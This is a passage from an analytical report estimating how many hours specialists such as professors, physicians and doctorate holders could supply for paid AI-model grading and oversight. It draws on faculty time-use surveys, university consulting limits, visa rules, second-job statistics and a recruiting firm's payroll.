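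Analysts who can get access to personnel registers or payroll records, which the OECD recommends for estimating headcounts, don't need a ratio. Without a ratio or these records, they can still use the definitions to set limits. The headcount cannot be lower than the FTE figure, and it cannot be more than ten times as high if the country leaves out everyone who spends less than 10% of the year on R&D. For Hungarian higher education in 2022, those limits are 11,804 and 118,040 researchers, a range too wide for planning but enough to catch a gross error.

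## Reading time-use surveys to see how full a specialist's week is

Time-use surveys show how full a specialist's week is, which research FTE figures cannot. In most of these surveys, full-time US academics average between 49 and 57 hours of work a week. A few hours of side work can fit on top of that, but a second, half-time job would be too much for most people.

### Three ways to measure working hours

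The cheapest method is to ask people how long they work in a typical week. To answer accurately, they would have to remember every spell of work and add up the lengths, usually in a few seconds. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared such answers with diaries and concluded that workers overstate their hours by 5 to 10%.

Frazis and Stewart dispute that estimate in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, which found errors in the main table behind it. One set of averages could be correct only if men made up minus 14% of the sample. They then repeated the comparison with US data from 2003 to 2007. People who gave their usual hours in the American Time Use Survey overstated them by 3.7 hours a week on average, while people who gave their actual hours for the previous week came within an hour of the diary figure. A survey that asks about last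 week is therefore more trustworthy than one that asks about a usual week.

In both analyses, the people who report the longest weeks also have the largest gaps between their answers and their diaries. Frazis and Stewart explain that anyone who exaggerates is more likely to end up in the group reporting long weeks, whatever their true hours. The pattern therefore doesn't show that professions with long hours exaggerate more. One person's answer of 70 hours deserves some scepticism, but the pattern is no reason to apply a larger discount to a whole profession's average. Frazis and Stewart also report, in a book chapter, that college graduates tend to overstate their hours compared with diaries.

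The second method is an activity diary, in which people record their work during the week. Iowa's three public universities do this every two years, assigning each faculty member a random week in the spring semester. According to Radio Iowa, this keeps exam periods or the start of term from skewing the results. A diary relies less on memory but takes more effort, and people can still embellish it. Faculty in Iowa have some reason to do so, because the University of Northern Iowa's *Faculty Activity Reporting, Spring 2025* (2025) tells them that the results will help inform outside groups about the valuable work they do.

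In the third method, people reconstruct their previous day, usually in an interview. The activities have to add up to 24 hours, so nobody can count the same hour twice. But people who can't remember what they did may describe what they normally do instead. A single day is also a poor guide to one person's week, so researchers need either many people or several days from each.

Some surveys ask only for percentages, which can't show how full a week is. The 2021 study *Faculty Time Allocation at Historically Black Universities*, for example, asked science and engineering faculty how they divide their time among teaching, research, service and outreach. Someone who works 40 hours a week could give the same answers as someone who works 65.

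### Busy people who don't reply

All three methods miss people who are too busy to take part, which would make the average too low. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who feel overworked may be keener to reply to a survey about workload.

The response rate limits how far either bias can shift the average. At Iowa State University, 85.5% of the 1,355 full-time faculty surveyed in spring 2023 responded, averaging 52.5 hours a week (Krapfl, 2023, *Survey*). Even if every nonrespondent worked 70 hours, the true average would be only about 55.

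Boise State University's study is much more vulnerable to nonresponse bias, because only 30 of about 550 invited faculty members volunteered. Those 30 averaged 61 hours a week, but if the other 520 averaged 53, the average for all 550 would be 53.4.

The largest recent survey of US professors had an even lower response rate. For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) emailed 130,785 professors at 158 research-intensive institutions between October 2022 and March 2023, and 4,357 (3.3%) completed the survey. Respondents had publication and grant records close to those of non-respondents, though medical schools were underrepresented. The two groups may still have worked different hours, since nobody knows how many hours the non-respondents worked.

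The researchers also varied the reminders and rewards at random to check for bias from people who didn't reply. If people who needed a reminder or a prize draw to take part gave different answers from the rest, those who never replied might differ too. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used this method in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* and found little sign of such a bias in how professors value their time.

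### What the surveys found

| Group | Data collected | Method | Average hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| US full-time faculty | 2003 | typical week | 53.4 |
| Boise State volunteers | April, probably 2013 | previous day | 61 |
| Medical-school clinical faculty | 2015–2018 | typical week | 57 (men), 54 (women) |
| Medical-school basic-science faculty | 2015–2018 | typical week | 56 (men), 54 (women) |
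| Iowa's three public universities | spring 2021 | one-week diary | 53.4 |
| Professors at 158 US research institutions | 2022–2023 | expected average over five years | 49.1 |
| Iowa State, all full-time faculty | spring 2023 | one-week diary | 52.5 |
| Iowa's tenured and tenure-track faculty | spring 2025 | one-week diary | 52 to 55, depending on the university |

The 2003 figure comes from the National Study of Postsecondary Faculty. Inside Higher Ed reports that faculty at four-year institutions worked 54.4 hours a week and spent 58% of their time on teaching, 22% on research and 20% on administration and other tasks.

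Iowa's diaries are the best evidence on the length of a week in term, because so many people return them and the series is long. The Gazette reports that the average was close to 59 hours in the early 1990s, 57 in 2007 and 53.4 in 2021, when 3,146 people responded. *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (Roepke, 2019) puts the week of tenured and tenure-track faculty at Iowa State at 54.8 hours. The figure was 54.1 in 2021 and 53.6 in 2023. The newest figure is 55, according to *Fewer Iowa university students being taught by tenured faculty* (Miller, 2026), so the decline may have stopped. These numbers should not be applied to all staff. *Faculty Activities at Iowa's Public Universities*, from the Iowa Board of Regents, reports that in 2021 tenured and tenure-track faculty across the three universities worked four to six hours a week more than those off the tenure track.

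Boise State's high total is the outlier, partly because the study counted conferences, receptions and professional travel as work. Its detail is more useful. Ziker's *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* reports that students interviewed the 30 volunteers about everything they had done from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. the day before, covering 166 days in all. Over the five weekdays, meetings took nearly 9 hours (17% of working time) and email took between 6 and 7 hours (13%). The volunteers also worked almost 10 hours over an average weekend, and research made up 27% of that work, compared with 17% on weekdays. For these people, an hour of side work on a Saturday would often compete with research.

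Myers and colleagues found a lower average than the other surveys, 49 hours, probably because they asked professors to forecast their weekly hours over the next five years. Those answers should include summers, whereas the Iowa and Boise State data come only from term. Bertolotti and colleagues used a slightly smaller sample of 4,003 and found a mean of 48.6 hours, made up of 18.5 for research, 18.1 for teaching and other work, 7.5 for administration and 4.5 for raising funds. The standard deviation was 10 hours, so if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about one professor in six works less than 39 hours and one in six more than 58.

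Physicians who teach at medical schools have weeks of similar length. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed faculty at 29 institutions between 2015 and 2018 and received 20,123 responses. The activities in AAMC's *Allocation and Perceptions of Effort* (2019) add up to 56.9 hours a week for men in full-time clinical posts and 54.0 for women, with about half of each total spent on patient care. Basic-science faculty spend almost no time on patient care and more on research, but their totals are within about an hour of those for clinicians. Physicians in private practice don't have the same research and teaching duties, so applying these totals to them is an assumption.

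For lawyers, the most readily available figure is often billable hours, but these would be a poor substitute for a time-use survey because they include only time that firms can charge to a client. They leave out training, administration and finding new clients, so a lawyer who bills 36 hours a week may work 50 (both figures are invented).

### Working time as a limit on h

The length of a specialist's working week can help us judge whether h, the paid hours per participant per year, is believable. A professor who works 54 hours a week and adds 10 hours of side work has a 64-hour week. The table shows the total weekly hours for other values, with the side work spread over 50 weeks. The values of h are invented.

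| Side work a year (h) | Side work a week | Total with a 49-hour job | Total with a 54-hour job | Total with a 61-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2 | 51 | 56 | 63 |
| 200 hours | 4 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| 500 hours | 10 | 59 | 64 | 71 |
| 1,000 hours | 20 | 69 | 74 | 81 |

An h of 200 hours a year looks easy to sustain, and 1,000 looks unrealistic for people who keep a full-time job. The surveys don't establish how many hours a week a specialist can work in total, so an analyst has to assume a limit. If the limit is 60 hours, someone with a 54-hour job can sell at most 6 hours a week, or 300 over a 50-week year. A limit of 65 hours would allow 550.

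The analyst should not also multiply the result by the free share of the week, because h already counts only the hours people sell outside their main jobs.

The surveyed week may already include some side work. Iowa's community engagement category, which takes up about an hour and a half a week, includes consultations. A professor who drops a consulting client can use that time to grade model answers without working a longer week.

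Spare time also varies around the average. Professors with 40-hour weeks could add 20 hours under a 60-hour limit, and they may be the most likely to sign up. The most accomplished researchers probably have less spare time than average. *The European research elite* (2025), which uses older survey data from 11 countries, found that the most productive tenth of academics in Germany worked 10.2 hours a week more than the rest. Adding that difference to a 54-hour week gives 64 hours before any side work, so a developer that wants only leading researchers should assume a lower h.

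### Time that could move to oversight

Specialists could free part of their existing week for oversight by handing off or dropping other tasks, most obviously administration. Tenured and tenure-track faculty at Iowa State spent 6.6 hours a week on administration and service in 2021, while department chairs spent 33 hours, according to Krapfl's *Faculty workweek report reflects pandemic shifts*.

Much of the paperwork comes from research grants. In early 2012 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US funding agencies and research institutions, surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects, and more than 13,000 of them (26%) responded. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators' time taken up by grant writing* reports that administration took 42% of their time for those projects, and that they thought better support could cut the paperwork by a quarter. The share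 was 44% in the 2018 survey, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities*. These percentages are shares of research time, not of the whole week. A specialist who spends 20 hours a week on federal projects (an assumed figure) would spend 8.8 of those hours on administration, and cutting that by a quarter would free 2.2 hours.

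In *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), a survey of astronomers and psychologists, lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each grant proposal, and those who spent longer were no more likely to be funded. Shorter applications might therefore free time with little harm to science. A researcher who skipped an application would free all 116 hours but lose the chance of a grant.

Peer review took 1.4% of weekday working time at Boise State, or about 43 minutes a week. Some people review far more, but on average, replacing it would free little time for oversight.

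Time spent on teaching and patient care is much harder to free up, because someone with similar skills has to take over the class or clinic. If a hospital releases one physician to check AI output and hires another to see the patients, the total supply of expert time does not grow. Research has no fixed timetable, but careers depend on it, and few researchers would willingly give it up.

Professors in the sample of Bertolotti and colleagues expect to spend 12 hours a week on administration and fundraising, which is a rough upper figure for displaceable time. If universities could remove a quarter of it, the same share as estimated for grant paperwork, each professor would gain 3 hours a week, or 150 a year, and 1,000 professors would gain 150,000 hours, equal to 75 full-time years. Many would presumably spend the time on research unless their employers assigned them to oversight. Hours that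 employers assign count as reassigned time, and hours that professors sell independently are part of h.

### Term and summer

Using a term-time figure for the whole year may understate how much side work people can do. *The European research elite* handles this by giving weeks with classes a weight of 60% and weeks without them 40%. With these weights, if professors work 54 hours a week in term, as in Iowa, and average 48.6 over the year, as in the national survey, they would work about 40 hours a week when there are no classes. The two surveys cover different people and use different methods, so this estimate is rough.

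With a limit of 60 hours a week and a 50-week year, a professor could sell 6 hours a week during the 30 weeks of term and 20 hours a week during the other 20 weeks. That makes 580 hours a year, compared with 300 if every week were as busy as a week in term. More than two-thirds of the 580 hours fall outside term, so a developer with a steady need for academic graders could have too few in October and more offers than it can use in July.

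However, time without classes is not necessarily free. Ziker writes that he does most of his research and writing during breaks. Someone who spends the summer on a book may be no more willing to take side work in July than in March. An analyst without data on summer hours in the field can calculate h both ways and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

### Whether good pay makes room in a full week

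A full week may matter little if busy people find time for work that pays well, and Bertolotti and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They asked professors to imagine two offers from their university, each lasting five years. One removed all their administrative duties in return for a lower salary, and the other added 20 hours of duties a month for a higher one. They combined the answers and found that the median professor valued an hour at $68. Professors with higher hourly earnings valued their time more.

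The median salary in the sample was $140,000 and the median week was 48 hours, or about $58 an hour over 50 weeks. So the typical professor wants somewhat more than ordinary pay for an extra hour, but not several times as much. OpenAI reportedly paid $100 an hour for answers to PhD-level questions, which is above the median value of an extra hour. On this evidence, the objection is partly right, and a 49-hour week does not stop a professor from taking side work at that rate.

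The evidence is weaker for large amounts of side work. Twenty hours a month is less than 5 hours a week, and professors would probably charge more for a tenth or twentieth weekly hour, since each additional hour takes a larger share of their remaining free time. The offers were also hypothetical and concerned administration. Professors might accept less for more interesting work, or ask for more if grading model answers turns out to be tedious.

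Higher pay can therefore affect w, the participation rate, much more than h, the hours each participant works per year. It might double the number of specialists who take part, and observed rates of side work can help check this. But doubling each participant's hours from 500 to 1,000 a year would mean a 74-hour week for someone with a 54-hour job, and few people would keep that up for any realistic pay. A developer that needs many more hours from a field of full-time professionals will mostly have to recruit more of them.

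## Estimating how many specialists may and would take paid side work

A developer can recruit more people only from specialists who are allowed to take side work and want it. In the formula, p is the permitted share and w is the participation rate. Official statistics don't include either figure for oversight work, so estimating them requires some judgement. The range can be narrowed for p with employers' rules and visa counts, and for w with data on second jobs and consulting.

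### University limits on outside work

US research universities commonly let professors spend about one day a week on outside work. At Washington University in St. Louis, outside its medical school, the practice since the 1940s has been "not to exceed an average of one day per week". Columbia University's *Faculty Consulting* lets professors consult for "up to 20 percent" of the time they owe the university. Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* sets a limit of "13 days per academic quarter", or 130 hours for people who consult by the hour.

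The table adds rules from MIT (2025), the University of California (as explained in UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies*), and Berkeley Lab, for staff at that US national laboratory (*Outside Employment and Consulting*, 2023). The last column converts each limit to hours a year. Where a rule gives a percentage or a weekly figure, the conversion assumes a 2,000-hour year of 50 weeks.

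| Employer | Group | Limit | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | full-time faculty | 130 hours a quarter | 520 |
| Columbia University | faculty | 20% of working time | 400 |
| MIT | faculty and senior researchers | 20% of working time | 400 |
| MIT | graduate students | 8 hours a week | 400 |
| Berkeley Lab | full-time employees | 32 hours a month | 384 |
| UC Merced | faculty on academic-year contracts | 312 hours from fall to spring | 312, plus summer |
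| MIT | principal researchers | 10% of working time | 200 |
| MIT | postdocs and other research staff | none without approval | 0 |

For most of these groups, the limits affect h, the hours each participant sells, more than p. A professor who sells 200 hours a year can stay within every faculty limit in the table. The limits would lower p only if a developer insisted on a large commitment. For example, a project that required 20 hours a week would exclude an MIT graduate student and any professor limited to one day a week.

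The limits are also looser for professors who have more free time. Stanford and the University of California set no cap on summer consulting by faculty on nine-month contracts who draw no university pay for the summer. Stanford also gives part-time faculty a larger allowance, so someone with a 75% appointment may consult for 29.25 days a quarter, more than twice the full-time limit.

Postdocs are much less free to take paid side work. In *Updated guidance on outside professional activities*, Skoczenski (2026), MIT's director of postdoctoral services, told MIT postdocs that they have no permitted time for outside work. MIT will review a proposal before the work starts if the activity is short and supports the postdoc's career, but paid grading of chemistry answers might not pass that review. Recruiters still seek postdocs, and USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026) advertises work as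 an AI trainer for "standout STEM postdocs and professors".

The need for approval can matter more than the number of hours. University of California faculty only have to report consulting annually, but they need prior approval for outside employment and should apply at least 45 days ahead. Grading model answers as an independent contractor probably counts as consulting, while a part-time job with a developer would be employment. Some oversight projects last only a few weeks, so they could end before the university decides on an application.

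### Conflicts of interest and confidentiality

Universities restrict what outside work can involve as well as how much time it takes. MIT requires it to have different goals from the person's ongoing research there. At Stanford, consulting may not give a client early or exclusive access to the university's research results. Both rules could interfere with oversight of the newest research, because the person best able to judge an answer about a new method may still be developing it. The Handshake project avoids much of this problem by asking academics to check how well a model interprets work they have already published.

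A developer's own contract can also be an obstacle. Before signing a consulting agreement, Stanford faculty must give the client a standard addendum, which the client must sign or acknowledge in writing. The addendum overrides any conflicting term. It rules out limits on publishing work done at Stanford and forbids professors to use confidential information from their university jobs. A developer can still keep its tasks secret under these terms, but a recruiting firm that won't accept changes to its standard contract would lose these applicants. Berkeley Lab requires an outside client to acknowledge the University of California's patent rights if the work might lead to an invention.

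Mercor's *Higher Education Expert*, a posting for professors and university administrators, says the work will not involve confidential information from any employer. This may reassure a university, but a drug or software company might still object to an employee training a model that its competitors can buy.

Company scientists probably have less freedom than professors to take side work, though the evidence is indirect. The National Academies' *Second Job* reports that in 1995, 8.9% of people with science and engineering doctorates who worked in for-profit companies had a second job, compared with 23% of those in private non-profit organisations. If both groups had wanted second jobs equally, the share allowed to take one would have been about 0.39 times as large in companies as in non-profits. That ratio is probably too low, because company scientists may have earned more and needed extra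 income less.

Staudt's *Academic Entrepreneurship and Inequality* found from tax records that about 43% of faculty at 25 US universities had earnings from outside a university in a given year. If they all had permission, p for professors is at least 0.43, and it must be higher because some professors who could take outside work do not.

### Visas

Many foreign specialists in the United States cannot take side work even if their employer allows it. US employers use the H-1B visa to hire foreign professionals. Duke University's *Required Activities for Maintaining Status* explains that an H-1B worker may work only for the employer that petitioned for the visa, and that any additional employer must file its own petition before the work begins. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Maintaining H-1B Status* says that H-1B employees cannot accept any outside pay, including speaking fees. Mercor's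 posting for professors excludes H-1B holders and people on STEM OPT, which lets recent foreign graduates in science and engineering work in the United States for a limited time.

Visa restrictions on side work affect few established specialists. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics* reports that 39,250 of the 908,700 employed people in its 2023 survey, or 4.3%, were temporary residents. The share was 19% among those who had earned their doctorate in the previous five years and about 0.5% among those more than ten years past it. Another 94,750 people were permanent residents, who do not face these restrictions.

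The survey covers only people with US doctorates, so the true share of temporary residents is probably higher. The share is much higher among junior researchers. FASEB (2025), a federation of biology societies, reports that temporary visa holders make up about a third of graduate students in science, and that over half of science postdocs are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. A developer that relies on postdocs therefore has to allow for many of them being subject to both visa rules and university rules.

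Visa restrictions do not always prevent side work. *Doubling Up* (Kannankutty and Morgan, 2001) found that 4.1% of scientists and engineers who were temporary residents had a second job in 1997, compared with 11.6% of US citizens. A specialist who lives in India or Germany as a citizen does not risk a US visa by taking side work. About 20% of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025 were outside the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*).

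### How many specialists have a second job

A little over 5% of US workers have more than one job, and the rate rises with education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multiple jobholders by contingent status on second job and selected demographic characteristics* lists 1,791,000 people with an advanced degree who had more than one job in July 2023. The Bureau put total employment in this group at 25,110,000, so the rate was 7.1%. The same calculation gives 5.4% for people with only a bachelor's degree and 3.5% for high school graduates who did not attend college.

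Recruiting firms usually hire specialists as independent contractors, and this arrangement is much less common than second jobs in general. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 492,000 of the 1,791,000 workers with advanced degrees who held a second job were independent contractors in that job. They made up 2.0% of all workers with advanced degrees.

These rates come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which is large enough for national estimates but doesn't separate doctorates from master's degrees. The rates are also for July, so they would miss professors who teach an extra course elsewhere during term.

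Older surveys of scientists found higher rates. The National Academies report that 16% of people with science and engineering doctorates had a second job in 1995. Kannankutty and Morgan found 15.1% in 1997, compared with 12.4% of scientists and engineers with a master's degree and 10.5% of those with a bachelor's degree. The rate for all scientists and engineers stayed between 11.1% and 11.9% from 1993 to 1997, so neither year looks unusual. The older surveys may have defined a second job differently from the 2023 survey, so the gap between 7.1% and 16% does not establish a decline.

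The share of specialists with a second job varies widely by field. In 1995, 33% of psychology doctorate holders had one, compared with 21% in health fields and 19% in the social sciences. In 1997, only 7.1% of engineers at all degree levels did. Clinical psychologists can see private patients in the evening, which may explain much of psychology's high rate, and they could find it easy to spend some of those hours grading instead.

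Many of these second jobs were unrelated to the person's expertise, which makes them weaker evidence that specialists would take oversight work. A physicist who runs a farm at weekends is willing to work longer hours but may not want to spend them on more physics. Two-thirds of the doctorate holders with a second job in 1995 said it was closely related to their degree, so about 10.6% of all doctorate holders had a closely related second job. In physics and astronomy, 37% of second jobs were unrelated to the degree.

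### Consulting by professors

Professors do outside work more often than these figures suggest. Staudt lists 17 earlier faculty surveys with response rates between 14% and 65%, and avoids the nonresponse problem by linking university payrolls to tax records for about 59,500 faculty from 2005 to 2018. Each year about 43% had outside earnings. About 32% had income from self-employment and 16% had wages from an employer outside the university, with some having both.

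Self-employment is the closer match to contract oversight work. But the tax records count any positive amount, so a professor who earned $500 for one day's advice counts the same as one who consults every week. Self-employment income averaged $8,056 across all the faculty, or about $25,000 among those who had any. The standard deviation was more than seven times the average, so a few people earned very large sums and most of the others with self-employment income probably earned far less than $25,000.

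The sample also leans towards successful researchers, because it includes only faculty whom universities paid from grants, at institutions that account for about a fifth of US research funding. Faculty at teaching colleges might be less likely to consult.

Much of the difference between 7% and 32% could come from the length of the period. If 12 professors each consult in a different month, a one-month survey would count one of them, while a year of tax records would show all 12. The annual count fits the formula better because h measures hours per participant over a year. But it includes many people who do very little side work, so analysts should not combine a w from annual records with the hours of regular contractors.

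### Peer review

Specialists will spend many hours judging other people's work for almost no pay, as journal peer review shows. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, equal to 50,000 years of full-time work.

In *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, Kovanis and colleagues (2016) used a model to estimate that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of biomedical peer reviews in 2015. If oversight work followed the same pattern, a participation rate of 0.2 would account for most of the hours a field would supply, and a higher rate would add people who contribute few hours.

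But reviewing is a poor guide to the level of w. Researchers review partly because others review their papers, and because editors often know the reviewers personally. Employers also treat reviewing as part of the job. The University of California, for example, does not count manuscript reviews towards its limit on outside work or require faculty to report them. An AI developer offers money instead, and its contractors have to work in their own time.

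### How pay changes participation

Specialists who already do this work seem to earn somewhat more per hour than in their main jobs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found an average difference of 15% to 25% among more than 1,000 lawyers, medical professionals, engineers and finance professionals on the platform of micro1, which recruits experts for AI developers. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*, so he has a stake in the subject.

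The pay premium for side work varied widely around the average. People in the top quarter for task difficulty and credential scarcity earned 35% to 50% more than in their main jobs, while those on routine tasks earned barely more. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. They interpret this as a sign that few people can do the hardest tasks.

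The data cover only people who accepted the platform's rates, so the premium does not show how much a developer would have to pay to attract others, such as surgeons who found those rates too low. The size of the premium also depends on how hourly pay in the main job is calculated. A professor's salary of $140,000 comes to $70 an hour over 2,000 hours, but $52 an hour if the professor works 54 hours a week for 50 weeks. Mercor's average rate, which Angelo gives as $86 an hour, is 23% above the first figure and 66% above the second. Contractors also go without the paid leave and pension contributions that come with many salaried jobs, so part of any premium only replaces those benefits.

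The survey by Bertolotti and colleagues points to a similar premium, since the median professor valued an extra hour at about 17% more than ordinary pay. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest that many specialists would take side work for a modest premium, at least for a few hours a week.

A developer needs to know how many more people would join if the work paid more. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in participation for each 1% change in pay. Suppose w is 0.08 at $100 an hour. The table shows w at higher rates for three assumed elasticities, each held constant as pay rises.

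| Pay per hour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| $150 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| $200 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the rate brings in only about 40% more people, and the developer must also pay the higher rate to people who would have worked for less. Total spending would rise by about 180% even if nobody worked longer hours. A developer might do better to raise pay only for the tasks it struggles to fill, which is roughly the pattern in micro1's data.

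People who need money are likely to respond differently to an offer of paid side work than people who don't. Kannankutty and Morgan found that scientists and engineers with a second job had a median salary of $39,000 in their main job in 1997, compared with $49,000 for those without one. Including the second job, their median earnings were $45,000, against $50,000 for the others. Job dissatisfaction mattered less, with about 14% of dissatisfied people holding a second job compared with 11% of satisfied ones. A rate that looks generous to a junior researcher may therefore do little to attract well-paid specialists.

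### Stated willingness and actual take-up

Surveys about hypothetical offers would greatly overstate w. Taken literally, the median value of $68 an hour in the survey by Bertolotti and colleagues implies that more than half of professors would accept work at $100 an hour. Yet only about a third have any self-employment income in a given year, and oversight is only one possible source of that income.

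Recruiting firms' numbers are lower still. Mercor told Angelo that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that 80% of them, or 24,000, were in the United States. If all 24,000 were among the 908,700 employed doctorate holders in NCSES's survey, they would make up 2.6% of that group. The real share must be smaller, because many contractors have other backgrounds. One contractor Angelo mentions used to work in news and social-media marketing, and her tasks include transcribing and rating videos. The 24,000 would be only 0.1% of all US workers with advanced degrees.

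This comparison can also understate willingness. Mercor has competitors, and it hires only as many people as its clients will pay for. Many specialists have never received an offer, and some who applied will have failed the vetting. Take-up is therefore limited by demand as well as supply, whereas w measures only supply. A low value of w based on recruiting firms' figures is a cautious estimate, and a developer that advertised widely could exceed it.

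### Why people join and leave

Some people start contract work because they lost a job. Angelo describes skilled contract work as a response to an unstable labour market, and the Verge and New York Magazine article mentioned earlier found laid-off lawyers and scientists doing it. Hours from laid-off specialists belong on the separate line for unemployed specialists, not in w.

Many people who already have a job also take a second one because they need money. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that people apply for jobs at about three times the normal rate in the month before they take a second one. It also found that nearly 16% of active job seekers on the site already had several jobs at the end of 2025. But most jobs in its data are in fields such as food service, retail and driving, and a professor who takes on grading work may have different reasons.

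Curiosity is probably one reason specialists would take paid side work. Handshake's offer to let academics test a model on their own papers seems designed to appeal to it, and requires no previous knowledge of AI. But curiosity may fade faster than financial need, since a chemist who wants to see what a model can do could find out in a weekend.

The work is also remote and has no set hours, so specialists can fit it around a main job without asking for a different schedule. That could attract people who have never had a second job, so estimates based on historical rates of second jobs could be too low.

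The same flexibility makes the income unreliable. Projects last weeks or months, and Mercor warns applicants for its higher-education work that it can shorten or end them early. It offers $850 to $1,000 per completed task but says the rate may change. Specialists who rely on the money may leave for steadier work, while those who earn it as extra income can wait for the next project. The contractor in Angelo's article had stayed about six months.

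Turnover affects how an analyst should read w. If 1,000 people work in the first half of a year and a different 1,000 work in the second, the annual count is 2,000, but only 1,000 are available at any time. A developer with a deadline in March needs the smaller figure.

### Low, middle and high values

A simple way to calculate p is to estimate the permitted share separately for two groups of employers, then deduct people with restrictive visas. All the values in the table are assumptions, including that half of a field's specialists work for universities and non-profits and half for companies and government. An analyst who knows the real split for a field should use it instead.

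| | Permitted share at universities and non-profits | Permitted share in companies and government | Deduction for visas | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.65 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.85 |

Professors' freedom to consult supports the middle value of 0.90 for universities, and the low value allows for fields with many postdocs. The middle value for companies is a little over half the university value. This is higher than the ratio of 0.39 from the 1995 survey because part of the gap in that survey probably reflects higher pay. The visa deduction starts from the 4.3% share of temporary residents in NCSES's survey and rises for fields with a larger share of recent graduates or people with foreign doctorates. The permitted share in companies has the weakest support of these numbers and affects p the most.

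For w, the evidence on second jobs measures p × w, so dividing by p gives w. At pay of about $100 an hour, reasonable assumptions are:

| | Share of all active specialists who take part (p × w) | Basis | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | half of the 2.0% of workers with advanced degrees who do contract work as a second job | 0.025 |
| Middle | 5% | half of the 10.6% of doctorate holders who had a closely related second job in 1995 | 0.08 |
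| High | 16% | as many as the doctorate holders who had any second job in 1995 | 0.20 |

The two halves are guesses about how many people would choose oversight over other side work, or add it. The low case is in line with what recruiting firms have achieved so far. The high case would require oversight to become as common as all second jobs combined were in the 1990s. The high case is still well below the 32% of research faculty who have self-employment income, but those faculty have more freedom and more offers than most specialists, and many of them do very little outside work.

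It is safer to vary the product of p and w between 1% and 16% than to vary each term separately, because the data constrain the product better than either term. Pairing the low p of 0.40 with the high w of 0.20, for example, gives a plausible 8%, but no particular evidence supports that combination. Varying p alone is useful only for estimating the effect of a change in the rules. If companies relaxed their policies and p rose from 0.65 to 0.85 while w stayed at 0.08, participation would rise from about 5% to 7%.

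For the 33,150 people with chemistry doctorates who work as physical scientists, the three cases give about 330, 1,700 and 5,300 participants. The value of w should probably be lower for engineering and higher for psychology, because psychology doctorate holders had second jobs at twice the average rate.

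## Estimating accepted hours per participant and checking them against payrolls

In the middle case for chemistry, about 1,700 people would take oversight work. Multiplying that number by h, the paid hours each participant works in a year, and y, the share of those hours that is accepted, gives the total accepted hours. Payrolls are a better guide to h than job postings, because total pay divided by the average hourly rate gives the hours worked. Developers rarely publish anything that measures y, so an analyst has to estimate it by combining the losses that individual projects describe.

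### Posted hours and actual hours

Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a posting for people with advanced degrees, lists 15 to 20 hours a week at $50 to $140 an hour. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which is open to people with a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience, lists 10 to 20 hours. But a Mercor posting for scientists and engineers, republished by Jobgether, requires 40 hours a week on weekdays.

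Few people with a full-time job could keep up even the part-time hours for long. A professor who already works 54 hours a week would work 71.5 after adding 17.5. Almost no one with another job could take the 40-hour posting, so hours sold under such contracts belong on the separate line for specialists without another job.

Actual hours vary more than the postings suggest. Angelo reports that some Mercor contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Built In, a technology jobs site, reports that some people get little work after they join, while others face sudden surges. Some projects also cap weekly hours. A specialist willing to work 15 hours a week may therefore get only three. This means h depends on the buyer's schedule as well as the specialist's free time.

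### Converting weekly hours into yearly hours

A participant's yearly hours are the average hours per working week multiplied by the number of weeks with work. At 17.5 hours a week, someone who works 50 weeks sells 875 hours. Projects last weeks or months, so someone who joins only one ten-week project sells 175 hours. Multiplying the posted weekly hours by 50 would overstate that person's contribution fivefold.

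Many people also leave, or wait a long time for another project. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, reports that Mercor has hired more than 100,000 contractors and has more than 30,000 active each week. On those figures, roughly three in ten of the people it has hired work in a typical week.

Because of this turnover, h has to match the way the analyst measured w. Suppose a firm has 30,000 places that are always full, each producing 270 hours a year, and 60,000 different people fill them over the year. The right h is 270 if w counts people working at one time, and 135 if it counts everyone who worked during the year. The middle value of w suggested for side work comes from a survey of people who held a second job at the time, so it should be used with hours per place.

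### Mercor's payroll

*When you go from $2 million a month*, by two Mercor engineers (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), reports that in May 2026 the company was paying over $2 million a day, or over $14 million a week, to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. The weekly figure is seven times the daily one, so the daily average includes weekends, and multiplying it by 365 gives about $730 million a year. Dividing the weekly payroll by the number of contractors gives average earnings of about $467 a week.

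Angelo's January figure for average pay was $86 an hour. Staton's Financial Times profile of Mercor gives $95, along with the same payroll of about $2 million a day and 30,000 experts. By late November 2026, Mercor was advertising an average contracted rate of $90. The May payroll works out to 270 hours a year per active contractor at $90 an hour, or 5.2 hours a week, and 256 hours a year at $95.

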